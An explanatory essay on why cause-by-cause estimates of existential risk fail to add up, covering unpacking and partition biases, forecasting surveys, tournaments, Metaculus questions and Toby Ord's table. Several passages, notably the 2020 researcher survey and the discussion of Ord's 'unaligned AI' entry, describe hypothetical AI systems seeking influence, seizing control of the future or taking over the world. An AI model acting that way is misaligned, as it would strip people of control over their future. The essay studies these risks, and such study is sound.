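Hill showed each planner a map and described a fictional deer hunter who had gone missing. The planners first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside the search area and that he had left it. Half of them then estimated the probability that he was in each of five segments of the area, and the other half estimated the probability that he had left it in each of five ways.

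| | First estimate of the whole | Sum of the five parts |
|---|---|---|
| The hunter is inside the search area | 82% | 107% |
| The hunter has left the search area | 19% | 72% |

Of the 32 planners, 25 gave estimates for the parts that added up to more than their first estimate of the whole. Overlap can't explain this, because a hunter can't be in two segments at once, or leave by two exits without making a return trip. Planners with long experience were no more consistent than the others.

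The planners who judged the exits were in a similar position to someone who starts with a low probability of catastrophe and then lists the routes to it. Their separate estimates added up to almost four times their first estimate. The rise in percentage points was also larger than for the segments, but with 16 people in each group, that difference was not statistically significant.

Afterward the planners estimated the two wholes again. Those who had judged the exits raised the chance that the hunter had left from 19% to 22%, and those who had judged the segments lowered it from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate for the event whose parts they had just considered. So most planners gave parts that contradicted their total, then kept the total about the same. Forecasters who publish both a total and a list of routes could be doing the same without noticing.

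We can't tell from such an inconsistency which figure is wrong. The segment probabilities were certainly too high on average, since they summed to more than 100%. For the exits, either the 72% or the 19% could be the worse estimate. Hill's earlier work suggests that planners tend to underestimate the chance that the missing person has left the search area. The most common reason for a long search is that the person has left and the planners were too slow to extend the area. Some search software rescales the planners' figures so that they sum correctly, but, as Hill notes, this doesn't undo the effect of unpacking on the judgments.

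In *Probability Judgments in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described to 52 physicians a 67-year-old man admitted to the hospital with a heart attack. They asked each physician for the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in the hospital, go home but die within a year, live for another one to ten years, or live more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to occur, so the probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which sum to 164%.

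Each physician judged only one outcome, so none of them gave inconsistent answers. The inconsistency appeared when the researchers combined the answers. The same thing can happen when someone splits a probability of catastrophe into pathways and asks virologists about pandemics, AI researchers about AI and military analysts about war. Each answer might look reasonable, but the sum could still be far too high.

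### When a longer description lowers the estimate

Unpacking can also have the opposite effect. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions of people and asked how likely something was to be true of each person. In one example, Sarah is a happy, energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. A second group judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third read the same question with horses instead of tarantulas.

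The three questions describe the same event, because "some types of pets" already includes both animals. Across the examples, the average probability for the general question was 56%. Naming a typical case, such as tarantulas, barely changed the average (57%), but naming an atypical one, such as horses, lowered it to 45%. The atypical word had this effect only when it was part of the description. When students just read it beforehand, in a list they had to memorize, the average was 55%.

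Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people judge a category by its typical members, so an untypical example lowers the estimate, as if people were averaging the cases instead of adding them. In an earlier experiment, students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause". The 2001 analysis rests on only seven examples, so it's hard to say how general the effect is, but Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues reported the same pattern in *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004). The pattern conflicts with support theory, which Rottenstreich had helped to develop and which says that unpacking can't lower a judgment.

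Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the probabilities people gave to a statement and to its opposite summed to more than 100% in some cases and less than 100% in others. Support theory predicts that they should sum to 100%.

A survey question about "an asteroid impact, a supervolcano or any other global catastrophe" might therefore get lower estimates than one about "a global catastrophe", if respondents think of AI or war when they read the general version. These results come from people judging a whole list at once. When people judge each part separately, studies still more often find that the estimates add up to more than the estimate for the whole. No fixed discount can correct for the effect of a description, because a description can raise or lower estimates depending on which examples it names.

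### Drifting toward equal shares

People's probability judgments depend on the number of categories as well as their names. In *Partition Priming in Judgment under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) compared two ways of asking whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. One wording made people think of two possibilities, that Sunday would be the hottest day or that it wouldn't. The other made them think of seven possible hottest days. Answers tended toward 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. Fox and Clemen (2005) describe it as a bias toward the "ignorance prior", the equal probabilities that someone with no information would assign.

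The effect seems real but variable. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of the 2003 experiments, supports it but finds that it depends more on context than expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the effect persists when people can express their uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

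*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models each judgment as a mixture of the evidence for the event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. Suppose a forecaster believes that if a catastrophe happens, the chances that AI, a pandemic or a war is responsible are 60%, 25% and 15%, and the equal prior gets 30% of the weight. If a questionnaire lists these three causes, AI receives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 33.3%, or 52%. If it instead splits AI into three entries, making five in all, the AI entries together receive 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 60%, or 60%.

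| | Forecaster's belief | AI as one entry | AI as three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Pandemic | 25% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| War | 15% | 20.5% | 16.5% |

Every column sums to 100%, so adding up the entries can't reveal the bias. The total for AI matches the forecaster's belief in the last column only because AI has three of the five entries. This drift could also explain part of the fault-tree result, because "all other problems" is only one branch, however many causes it covers.

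A different problem arises when a questionnaire asks about each route separately, because each question then has two possible answers, yes and no, and estimates drift toward 50%. If a forecaster believes that each of ten disjoint routes has a probability of 1%, but gives a tenth of the weight to an even split between yes and no, each answer will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, and the sum will be 59% instead of 10%. Real forecasters may well drift less, especially on subjects they know, but even a slight drift matters when the probabilities are small and the list is long.

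### Dividing a budget among existential risks

People also tend to spread money evenly over the categories they are shown. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found this in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, when participants divided money among beneficiaries. In a related experiment, the tendency was weaker among people with more relevant experience.

The budget experiments by Elga and colleagues gave people a harder problem of this kind. Participants played the director of an organization with $100 million to spend on three independent existential risks. For each risk, they saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that chance. They tried to minimize the chance that any of the three disasters occurred. The first experiment had 783 participants, and two later versions with different wording had 797 and 492.

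The best allocation depends on each risk's ratio of the chance of surviving it to the number of percentage points the full budget would add to that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio equals the next lowest, and then to both. For example, suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 50%, 60% and 75%, and the full budget of $100 million would add 20 points to any one of them. The best plan spends $75 million on the first risk and $25 million on the second, which brings both to 65%, and nothing on the third. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 22.5% to 31.7%. An even split would raise it to only 30.9%, which loses about a tenth of the possible gain in this example.

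The participants' allocations were too even. Elga and colleagues measured evenness on a scale from 0 (all the money goes to one risk) to about 1.1 (each risk gets a third). The best allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03. This comparison seems to use the average allocation for each task, which would exaggerate the evenness if participants favored different risks.

The finding that participants neglected the risks with the lowest chance of survival doesn't depend on that measure. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model of how strongly participants responded to each piece of information. The weight on how much the money would help was 2.4, not far below the 3.0 that best matched the ideal allocations. The weight on the existing chance of survival was only 1.0, while the best match was 3.6.

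Participants don't seem to have been adding the three survival chances when they should have multiplied them. Maximizing the sum would mean spending the whole budget on the risk where money helps most, and few allocations looked like that. Changing the wording didn't help. One version showed participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which is nearly all one needs to find the best plan. Their allocations were no better, and 59% of the people recruited for that version failed to finish or failed an attention check, compared with about a third for the other versions.

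Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labeled with the overall risk that would remain. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it, and their participants were members of the public, not officials. Real projects also tend to have diminishing returns, which would justify spreading money more evenly than in the experiment. Every task had three risks, so the study can't show whether people would give AI more money if it were listed as two risks, though the work on partition dependence suggests they would.

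### Telling overlap from bias

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose parts that couldn't occur together. A patient can't both die in the hospital and live for another ten years, so a sum of 164% had to be a mistake. Routes to catastrophe can usually overlap, and when they do, their probabilities should add up to more than the probability of catastrophe. Overlap and unpacking bias both raise the sum above that probability, so we can't tell from the sum alone which is responsible.

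Suppose a forecaster gives a total of 20% and three routes of 10% each, so the routes add up to 10 points more than the total. As shown earlier, this excess should equal the expected number of routes beyond the first. If the forecaster believes that exactly two routes occur in 6% of futures and all three in 2%, the expected number is 6% + 2 × 2% = 10%, and the estimates are consistent. If the forecaster instead believes that exactly two routes occur in 3% of futures and all three never do, overlap accounts for only 3 points. The other 7 points are an inconsistency, so either the route estimates are too high or the total is too low.

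Correcting for the wrong problem makes the estimates worse. If the whole excess comes from overlap, scaling each route down to 6.7% makes the figures sum to 20% but understates each route's probability. If most of the excess comes from unpacking, a forecaster who attributes it all to overlap will believe in links between the routes for which there is no evidence.

A sum that matches the total doesn't prove the forecast is consistent either. If the forecaster above had given a total of 30%, the figures would have added up but contradicted the belief that some futures contain two or three of the routes.

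Hill cites a 2003 study by Cahan, Gilon and colleagues in which 65% of physicians gave subadditive estimates for the possible causes of a patient's chest pain. A patient can have two such conditions at once, so whether those physicians made an error depends on whether the question asked for a single cause. Asking which route would bring about the catastrophe *first* avoids this ambiguity, because each future then belongs to only one route. If the estimates for the routes still add up to more than the estimate for the whole, the excess must come from the judgments.

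### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have used a similar check on language models, which many people now ask for forecasts. One can ask a model separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A or B" and "A and B", then check whether the answers fit the earlier rule for two overlapping routes. Overlap can't explain a mismatch, because the rule already accounts for it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), two of the researchers behind the budget experiments, tested models against rules of this kind in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. The models' answers often broke these rules, and the errors were systematic and resembled people's.

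In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by how much a trader could gain from it. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader can bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

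The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. A model can also pass the check without being accurate, since answering 50% to every question would satisfy the rule perfectly.

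## Surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms that split risk by cause

Most published figures for the risk from each cause combine many people's answers, so they depend on the questions asked and how the answers were combined. Researchers commonly ask in one of three ways. They can have respondents suppose that a catastrophe has happened and divide 100% among the possible causes. They can ask separately how likely each cause is to produce a catastrophe, and also ask about the total risk. Or they can ask, separately for each cause, whether a catastrophe would be due to that cause if one occurred. The first method makes each respondent's shares add up to 100%, but it doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The other two don't force the answers to add up, and different people may answer each question.

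### Dividing up an AI catastrophe

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios".

- *Superintelligence*: a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
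- *Influence-seeking AIs*: training accidentally teaches several AIs to seek influence, and once they are capable enough, humans die out or lose all control of the future.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. Futures that also contain either of the two scenarios above don't count.
- *War*: people deliberately bring about the catastrophe in a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
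- *Misuse*: someone intentionally misuses AI, except in a war that would not have happened without AI.

The exceptions are rules that assign a future to one scenario when more than one could apply. If AIs with easy-to-measure goals erode human control for decades and a hostile superintelligence then takes over, that future counts only under superintelligence. The war scenario's definition requires human action to be the "proximate cause", so a war that merely weakens governments, allowing an AI to seize power afterward, counts under AI, not war.

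The survey gave no rule for classifying some overlapping cases. For example, several influence-seeking AIs might wreck society before one of them takes over the world, which seems to fit both of the first two scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett later acknowledged limitations in the design, especially over whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

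The condition was also unclear. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it. The three researchers meant to include such cases but hadn't told respondents, and one respondent recalled being unsure about them. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each possible future was and still give different shares, because they were dividing up different sets of futures.

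The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were 25% for "other scenarios" and 15% to 18% for the five, close to the 16.7% that an even split among six options would give. Individual answers were far from even. Almost all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 64% gave at least three of them 10% or less, and every scenario had someone who gave it 70% or more. The averages are similar mostly because the researchers disagreed about which scenarios were likely, and less because of the drift toward equal shares that psychologists have found in experiments.

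Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). They assigned a large share of the probability to "other scenarios", and some described the ones they had in mind, most of which nobody had written up publicly.

Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett note that these respondents may have done so only because they had come to expect other scenarios to happen first. One scenario's share can fall because another has become more likely, as with competing causes of death.

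### Why medians need not add up

The six medians in this survey sum to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, while the means sum to at least 100%. The medians can sum to less than 100% even if no respondent made a mistake. For example, three people might each be certain that a catastrophe will happen, but the first is sure that AI will cause it, the second a pandemic and the third a war. Each cause then gets one answer of 100% and two of 0%, so its median is 0%. The three medians sum to 0%, although all three people put the total at 100%.

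The medians can also sum to more than 100%. If each of the three people instead rules out a different one of the three causes and gives 50% to each of the other two, each cause gets answers of 0%, 50% and 50%. The median for each cause is then 50%, and the three medians sum to 150%.

Means don't have this problem. When the same people answer every question and each person's answers sum to that person's total, the mean answers sum to the mean total. In both examples the mean is 33.3% for each cause. But a few extreme answers can dominate a mean, which matters when forecasters differ by factors of thousands.

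In three of the 2020 survey's scenarios, misaligned AI takes control of the future. The medians for those three sum to between 30% and 37.5%, but the median respondent's combined probability for them was 50%. Anyone who wants a median for a group of causes should add up each person's figures first, then take the median of the totals.

Converting shares into probabilities raises a similar problem. Suppose one forecaster puts the total at 40% and attributes a tenth of it to war, while another puts the total at 2% and attributes nine tenths to war. Their probabilities of a catastrophe due to war are 4% and 1.8%, which average 2.9%. Multiplying the average total (21%) by the average share (50%) gives 10.5% instead. Averaging the shares weights both forecasters equally, although one thinks a catastrophe is twenty times as likely as the other does.

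### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of separate unconditional forecasts comes from a tournament held from June to October 2022, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the others were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a summary for the institute, lists the superforecasters' median probabilities by 2100:

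| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The biological row is itself the sum of two medians, one for engineered pathogens and one for natural ones. The tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the institute asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, which most participants answered.

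For catastrophe, the sum is about one percentage point below the total. Overlap can't explain the gap, because it makes a sum too high. If the figures were one person's beliefs, they would leave at least 1.07% for causes not on the list, which seems reasonable. But for extinction, the listed causes account for less than half of the total. A forecaster with those beliefs would have to think that humanity would most likely die out from something other than AI, nuclear war, disease or a natural disaster.

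Probably few participants believe this, because much of the gap comes from taking medians. The table below pools the extinction forecasts of superforecasters and experts and converts them into a yearly risk from 2023 to 2100. It leaves out forecasts of exactly zero, which were 3% to 6% of the answers.

| Yearly extinction risk | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.0055% | 0.120% |
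| Nuclear war | 0.0013% | 0.0009% | 0.021% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 0.008% |
| Sum | 0.0142% | 0.0065% | 0.149% |
| Total, asked separately | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 0.165% |
| Sum as a share of the total | 50% | 48% | 90% |

The three causes account for half of the total when medians are used and 90% when means are used. The means leave a tenth for pathogens and everything unnamed, so the forecasts are much closer to consistent than they appear from the medians. But the means mostly reflect the most worried participants, one of whom put the total at 4% a year, and the less worried ones may have been less consistent. Some forecasters prefer geometric means because they limit the influence of extreme answers, but the forecasts look no more consistent with them than with medians.

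The experts' median estimates were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. For catastrophe, AI (12%) and nuclear war (8%) add up to the full 20%, leaving nothing for pandemics. For extinction, the same two causes (3% and 0.55%) add up to only 3.55%. About 30 AI experts estimated the risk from AI and nuclear specialists estimated the risk from nuclear war, while experts from several fields estimated the totals. People may specialize in a danger because it worries them. If so, adding each field's estimate for its own subject would give too high a sum.

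The tournament's causes could also overlap. According to Hadshar, participants who explained how AI might kill most of humanity mentioned nuclear and biological weapons. Under the nuclear question's rule for such cases, nuclear weapons counted as a proximate cause only if the event would have been much less likely had they unexpectedly failed.

If an AI could have killed everyone just as easily with a virus, the nuclear weapons it used are not a proximate cause. But this test depends on what would have happened without the weapons, so, like removal effects, it can count a future twice or not at all. For example, if a faulty AI starts a nuclear war by accident, applying a similar test to AI would put that future under both AI and nuclear weapons.

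Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the estimates as highly correlated across topics. This correlation between people's opinions doesn't show that the catastrophes themselves are linked. A pessimistic forecaster may give high figures for two causes and still consider them independent.

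Such correlation should help the medians add up. If participants ranked in the same order on every question, all the medians would come from the same person. The extinction medians still sum to far less than the total, so the rankings must have differed a good deal, or many participants gave totals well above the sum of their own figures for the separate causes.

Probabilities this small also depend on the format of the answer. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that people in a related public survey gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, since they were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. Even a far weaker effect would be larger than the roughly twofold gap between 0.47%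 and 1%.

Later work has not settled whose figures to use. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either experts or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 short-run questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. So there is no track record that favors either 2% or 12% as the probability of an AI catastrophe.

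### The Ragnarök questions on Metaculus

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, uses separate conditional questions. The site's headline figure for a question is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The series starts from a question by the user Tamay (2018), *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which refers to a fall within any five-year period. For the other questions, forecasters assume that such a catastrophe occurs and forecast whether it will be due to a particular cause.

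| If a global catastrophe occurs, is it due to | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% |
| Other risks | 21% | 20.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% | 9% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2% |
| Bioengineering | 27% | 23% |
| Sum | 132% | 111.6% |

The 2024 figures add up to 105% without bioengineering. The 2025 figure for Metaculus' bioengineering question is from January, the one for nuclear war is from June, and the rest are from October, including those for Metaculus' questions on AI and nanotechnology and for "other risks", which Tamay (2021) added later. The AI figure was still 25% in June 2026, when the question had 468 forecasters.

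The use of medians doesn't seem to explain the excess. In autumn 2024 the mean forecast was 40.2% for Tamay's question on AI, 30.3% for Metaculus' on nuclear war, 29.4% for Tamay's on bioengineering and 18.5% for Tamay's on climate change, where the median was 5%. Even without the other three causes, these means sum to 118.4%, compared with 93% for the four medians. If the same people had answered every question, and each had divided 100% among the causes, the means could not have summed to more than 100%.

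One possible explanation is that different people answered each question. The AI question had 368 forecasters at the time and the bioengineering question had 219. A year later, only 33 people had answered the question about other risks. People may be more likely to answer questions about dangers they take seriously. For example, 100 people might put AI at 70% and bioengineering at 30%, while another 100 hold the opposite view. If each group answers only the question about its main worry, both forecasts will be 70%. They will sum to 140%, even though each person's own probabilities sum to 100%.

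Another explanation is that the questions don't refer to the *first* catastrophe. A commenter on an earlier summary of the forecasts gave the example of a nuclear war in 2030 and a bioengineered pandemic in 2060. If each killed a tenth of humanity, forecasters could reasonably expect a yes on both questions. A single disaster might also have two causes. Under this reading, a sum of 132% means that futures with a catastrophe contain 1.32 of the listed causes on average.

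That reading is at least arithmetically possible. In October 2024 Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* put the chance of any catastrophe at 30%. Multiplying that by the 2024 shares gives unconditional probabilities that sum to 39.6%, so there would have to be 0.096 causes beyond the first, averaged over all futures. If the causes were independent, the average would be 0.058, and the total would be 33.8% instead of 30%. A moderate common cause, such as a collapse of international cooperation, could account for the difference. By August 2025 the total had risen to 35%, and the same calculation with the 2025 shares requires an average of 0.041 extra causes, slightly less than independence would produce.

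Both explanations probably contribute, along with the tendency to overestimate parts when judging them one at a time. The sums alone can't separate these effects, but Metaculus could do so by asking what will cause the first catastrophe and having each forecaster divide 100% among the answers.

The series also has questions about whether each kind of catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. The 2025 figures were 22% for AI, 5% for nuclear war, 7% for a biological catastrophe, 49% for nanotechnology, 1% for climate change and 23.9% for other risks. Multiplying the total by each cause's share and its figure, then adding the results, gives about a 5% chance of a population loss that large by 2100. AI contributes 1.9 points and "other risks" 1.7. The contribution from "other risks", a third of the result, depends on two questions that only about 35 people had answered. Any double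 counting in the shares also affects the result, because the calculation treats them as parts of one whole.

*Is it so much to ask*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an earlier version of this calculation with the forecasting platform's most popular question on human extinction. The series implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population, or 3.66% when forecasters with good track records were given more weight, while the extinction question stood at 0.3%. Strictly, these figures are compatible, although the essay suggests they contradict each other. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people, and the survivors of most such collapses might recover. The essay also relays reasons to distrust all of these forecasts. Forecasters have little incentive to do well on such questions and get extremely poor feedback, and some have joked about betting against extinction because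 nobody would be left to collect if they lost.

### A list whose entries overlap on purpose

The forecasting group Samotsvety published a list in October 2024 that makes no attempt to keep its causes apart. Seven forecasters estimated how likely each of 16 calamities was to kill more than a million people directly in any single year of the next ten. This is a far lower threshold than existential catastrophe, and the group presented the calamities as possible precursors. The highest probabilities were these:

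| Calamity | Probability |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
| The unexpected | 21% |
| World War III specifically | 12% |
| AI | 10% |
| Climate change | 2.5% |
| Unintentional chemical or biological harm | 2.4% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |

With the remaining entries, the list sums to about 98%. But an event counts under every heading that fits it. In the group's example, an AI invents a biological weapon that someone uses in World War III, and the event counts under AI, biological weapons and World War III. It would also count under war, so one disaster would count under four entries.

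One of the forecasters, while estimating the chance of something unexpected, remarked that the sum gave an "EV of like ~1". EV means expected value, here the expected number of entries that come true. Even when that number is near one, the chance of any calamity can be well below 100%. If two entries came true in half of all futures and none did in the other half, the expected number would be one and the chance of any calamity would be 50%.

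Removing World War III and a US civil war (0.92%) gives a better estimate, since the entry for war already includes both. The other entries sum to 85%, so the chance of at least one is between 23%, the largest single entry, and 85%. If the events were independent, it would be about 61%. Some overlaps, notably between AI and war, would lower this figure, but the forecasters did not estimate their size.

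The forecasters weren't sure how to apply the rule. Their estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI in that case, and a 20% chance otherwise. This comes to 40% overall (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%), and the forecaster explicitly included wars fought with AI. Another didn't know whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI entry. Part of the spread may therefore reflect different readings of the question as well as different views of AI.

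*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a future that would test any of these schemes. In the 2030s a war between great powers turns biological and nuclear, automated weapons make it worse, and at least 600 million people die. On Samotsvety's list this would count under war, World War III and biological weapons, and perhaps under AI. In the tournament and the Ragnarök series it might not count at all, because 600 million is only about 7% of humanity. Samotsvety's forecasters suggested that catastrophes with several causes would be interesting to look at. Estimates for just the most important pairs, such as AI and war, would narrow the range between 23% and 85%.

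## Breakdowns published by individuals

If the figures in one person's breakdown don't fit together, the cause must be overlap, rounding, an unclear definition or a mistake, because there are no medians to combine and no questions that only some people answered. The best-known examples are fairly consistent. Readers cause more of the trouble by treating a figure for one pathway, or for one kind of catastrophe, as the total.

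### Toby Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how likely each source of risk is to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird (2020), who collected published estimates of this kind in a database, includes most of the entries in Ord's table:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
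| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
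| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

Anthropogenic risks come from human activity. The "other" anthropogenic risks are dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, radical scientific experiments and aliens, though the last does not obviously fit the definition.

The entries sum to 19.0%. The formula for independent routes gives 17.8%, and Ord states a total of about 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Rounding is enough to explain the gap between the last two figures, so it need not reflect an allowance for common causes. Anything between 15.4% and 18.2% rounds to 1 in 6, including the figure for independent routes, which is 1 in 5.6. The plain sum is 1 in 5.3 and would have rounded to 1 in 5.

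Ord's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the entries overlap. If each entry is the chance that a source will be the one that causes the catastrophe, the entries do not overlap and the total should be 19.0%.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty Ord reports in the table's caption, where he writes that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Under independence, changing the AI entry alone by that factor would move the total from 17.8% to 11.8% or 36.1%. In a separate essay, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that the range wasn't wider. A commenter there suggested that Ord had rounded to the nearest power of ten, which would change a figure by at most a factor of about 3.2. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 aren't powers of ten.

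### What Ord says about combining risks

In chapter 6, Ord considers two risks, one of 10% and one of 20%. The combined risk could be anywhere from 20% to 30%, depending on how the two are related, and would be 28% if they were independent. He expects most pairs of existential risks to be positively correlated, because they share causes and solutions. That would make the total somewhat lower than if the risks were independent.

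He also points out that the larger risk matters more than its size suggests. If the two risks are independent, eliminating the 20% risk lowers the total by 18 percentage points and eliminating the 10% risk lowers it by 8, so eliminating the first is worth 2.25 times as much as eliminating the second, rather than twice as much.

Appendix D shows how strong such effects become when the risks are large. Four independent risks of 50% sum to 200%, but the total risk is 93.75%. Eliminating one of them lowers the total risk only to 87.5%, since the other three would probably destroy the world anyway. Eliminating the second lowers it to 75%, the third to 50%, and the last to zero, so each elimination lowers the total risk by twice as much as the one before. With a 10% risk and a 90% risk, eliminating the larger lowers the total risk by 81 times as much as eliminating the smaller.

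Ord is considering humanity's entire future here, and the total risk over that period could be very high. Elga notes that the appendix also covers the opposite case, in which all the risks are close to zero and the effect makes very little difference. Ord's figures for this century are nearer to that case. He puts the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics. If the risks are independent, eliminating the AI risk would lower the total by 9.1 percentage points and eliminating engineered pandemics would lower it by 2.8, a ratio of 3.2.

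### What "unaligned AI" includes

The AI entry makes up more than half of the sum, and readers disagree about what it covers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe that Ord might have had in mind:

- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want;
- systems that are trying, but make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that obey their operators, who then use them against everyone else;
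- systems that follow the values humanity professes, which turn out to be the wrong ones;
- systems that never pursue goals of their own but have dangerous side effects, such as upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord writes mostly about the first kind, in which an AI seizes control of the future. He then says there are "other threats too" and mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. He doesn't say whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them.

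In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord derives his 10% from two steps. He puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future at 20%. A gradual handover of power seems to fit the second step as well as a sudden takeover does. A dictator who keeps firm control of a superintelligent AI doesn't obviously fit, because some humans would still be in charge.

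The ambiguity affects the rest of the table too. If the dictator scenario doesn't belong under "unaligned AI", it might belong under "other anthropogenic risks", which includes dystopian scenarios, or it might belong nowhere. If it belongs nowhere, the list isn't exhaustive and the true total is higher than 1 in 6. Aird thought at least four of the five kinds could contribute substantially to existential risk, and would have been more worried than the 10% implies if Ord had left some of them out.

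The entry for unforeseen risks raises similar doubts. Together with the "other" entry, it makes up 28% of the sum, a larger share than most forecasters reserve for a residual. A commenter on the same essay objected that if such risks each had about a 3% chance of causing extinction, smaller disasters of the same kinds, killing perhaps a tenth of humanity, should be much more frequent, and we don't observe them. Another replied that some dangers have no common smaller version. For example, an AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone. Dangers that do have smaller versions wouldn't remain unforeseen for long, so the unforeseen ones disproportionately lack them. Probably the better answer, also raised in the discussion, is that the main unforeseen risks would come from technologies nobody has built yet, so we couldn't have seen small versions of them.

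### How readers have misread the table

The most common mistake is to treat Ord's figures as probabilities of extinction, when they also cover permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. In their introduction to the interview, Wiblin and colleagues give humanity "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century". The commenter who raised the question of smaller disasters also thought the estimates were too high, because a pandemic could hardly kill people in remote villages, in submarines and on the International Space Station. That is a good argument against extinction but a much weaker one against permanent collapse.

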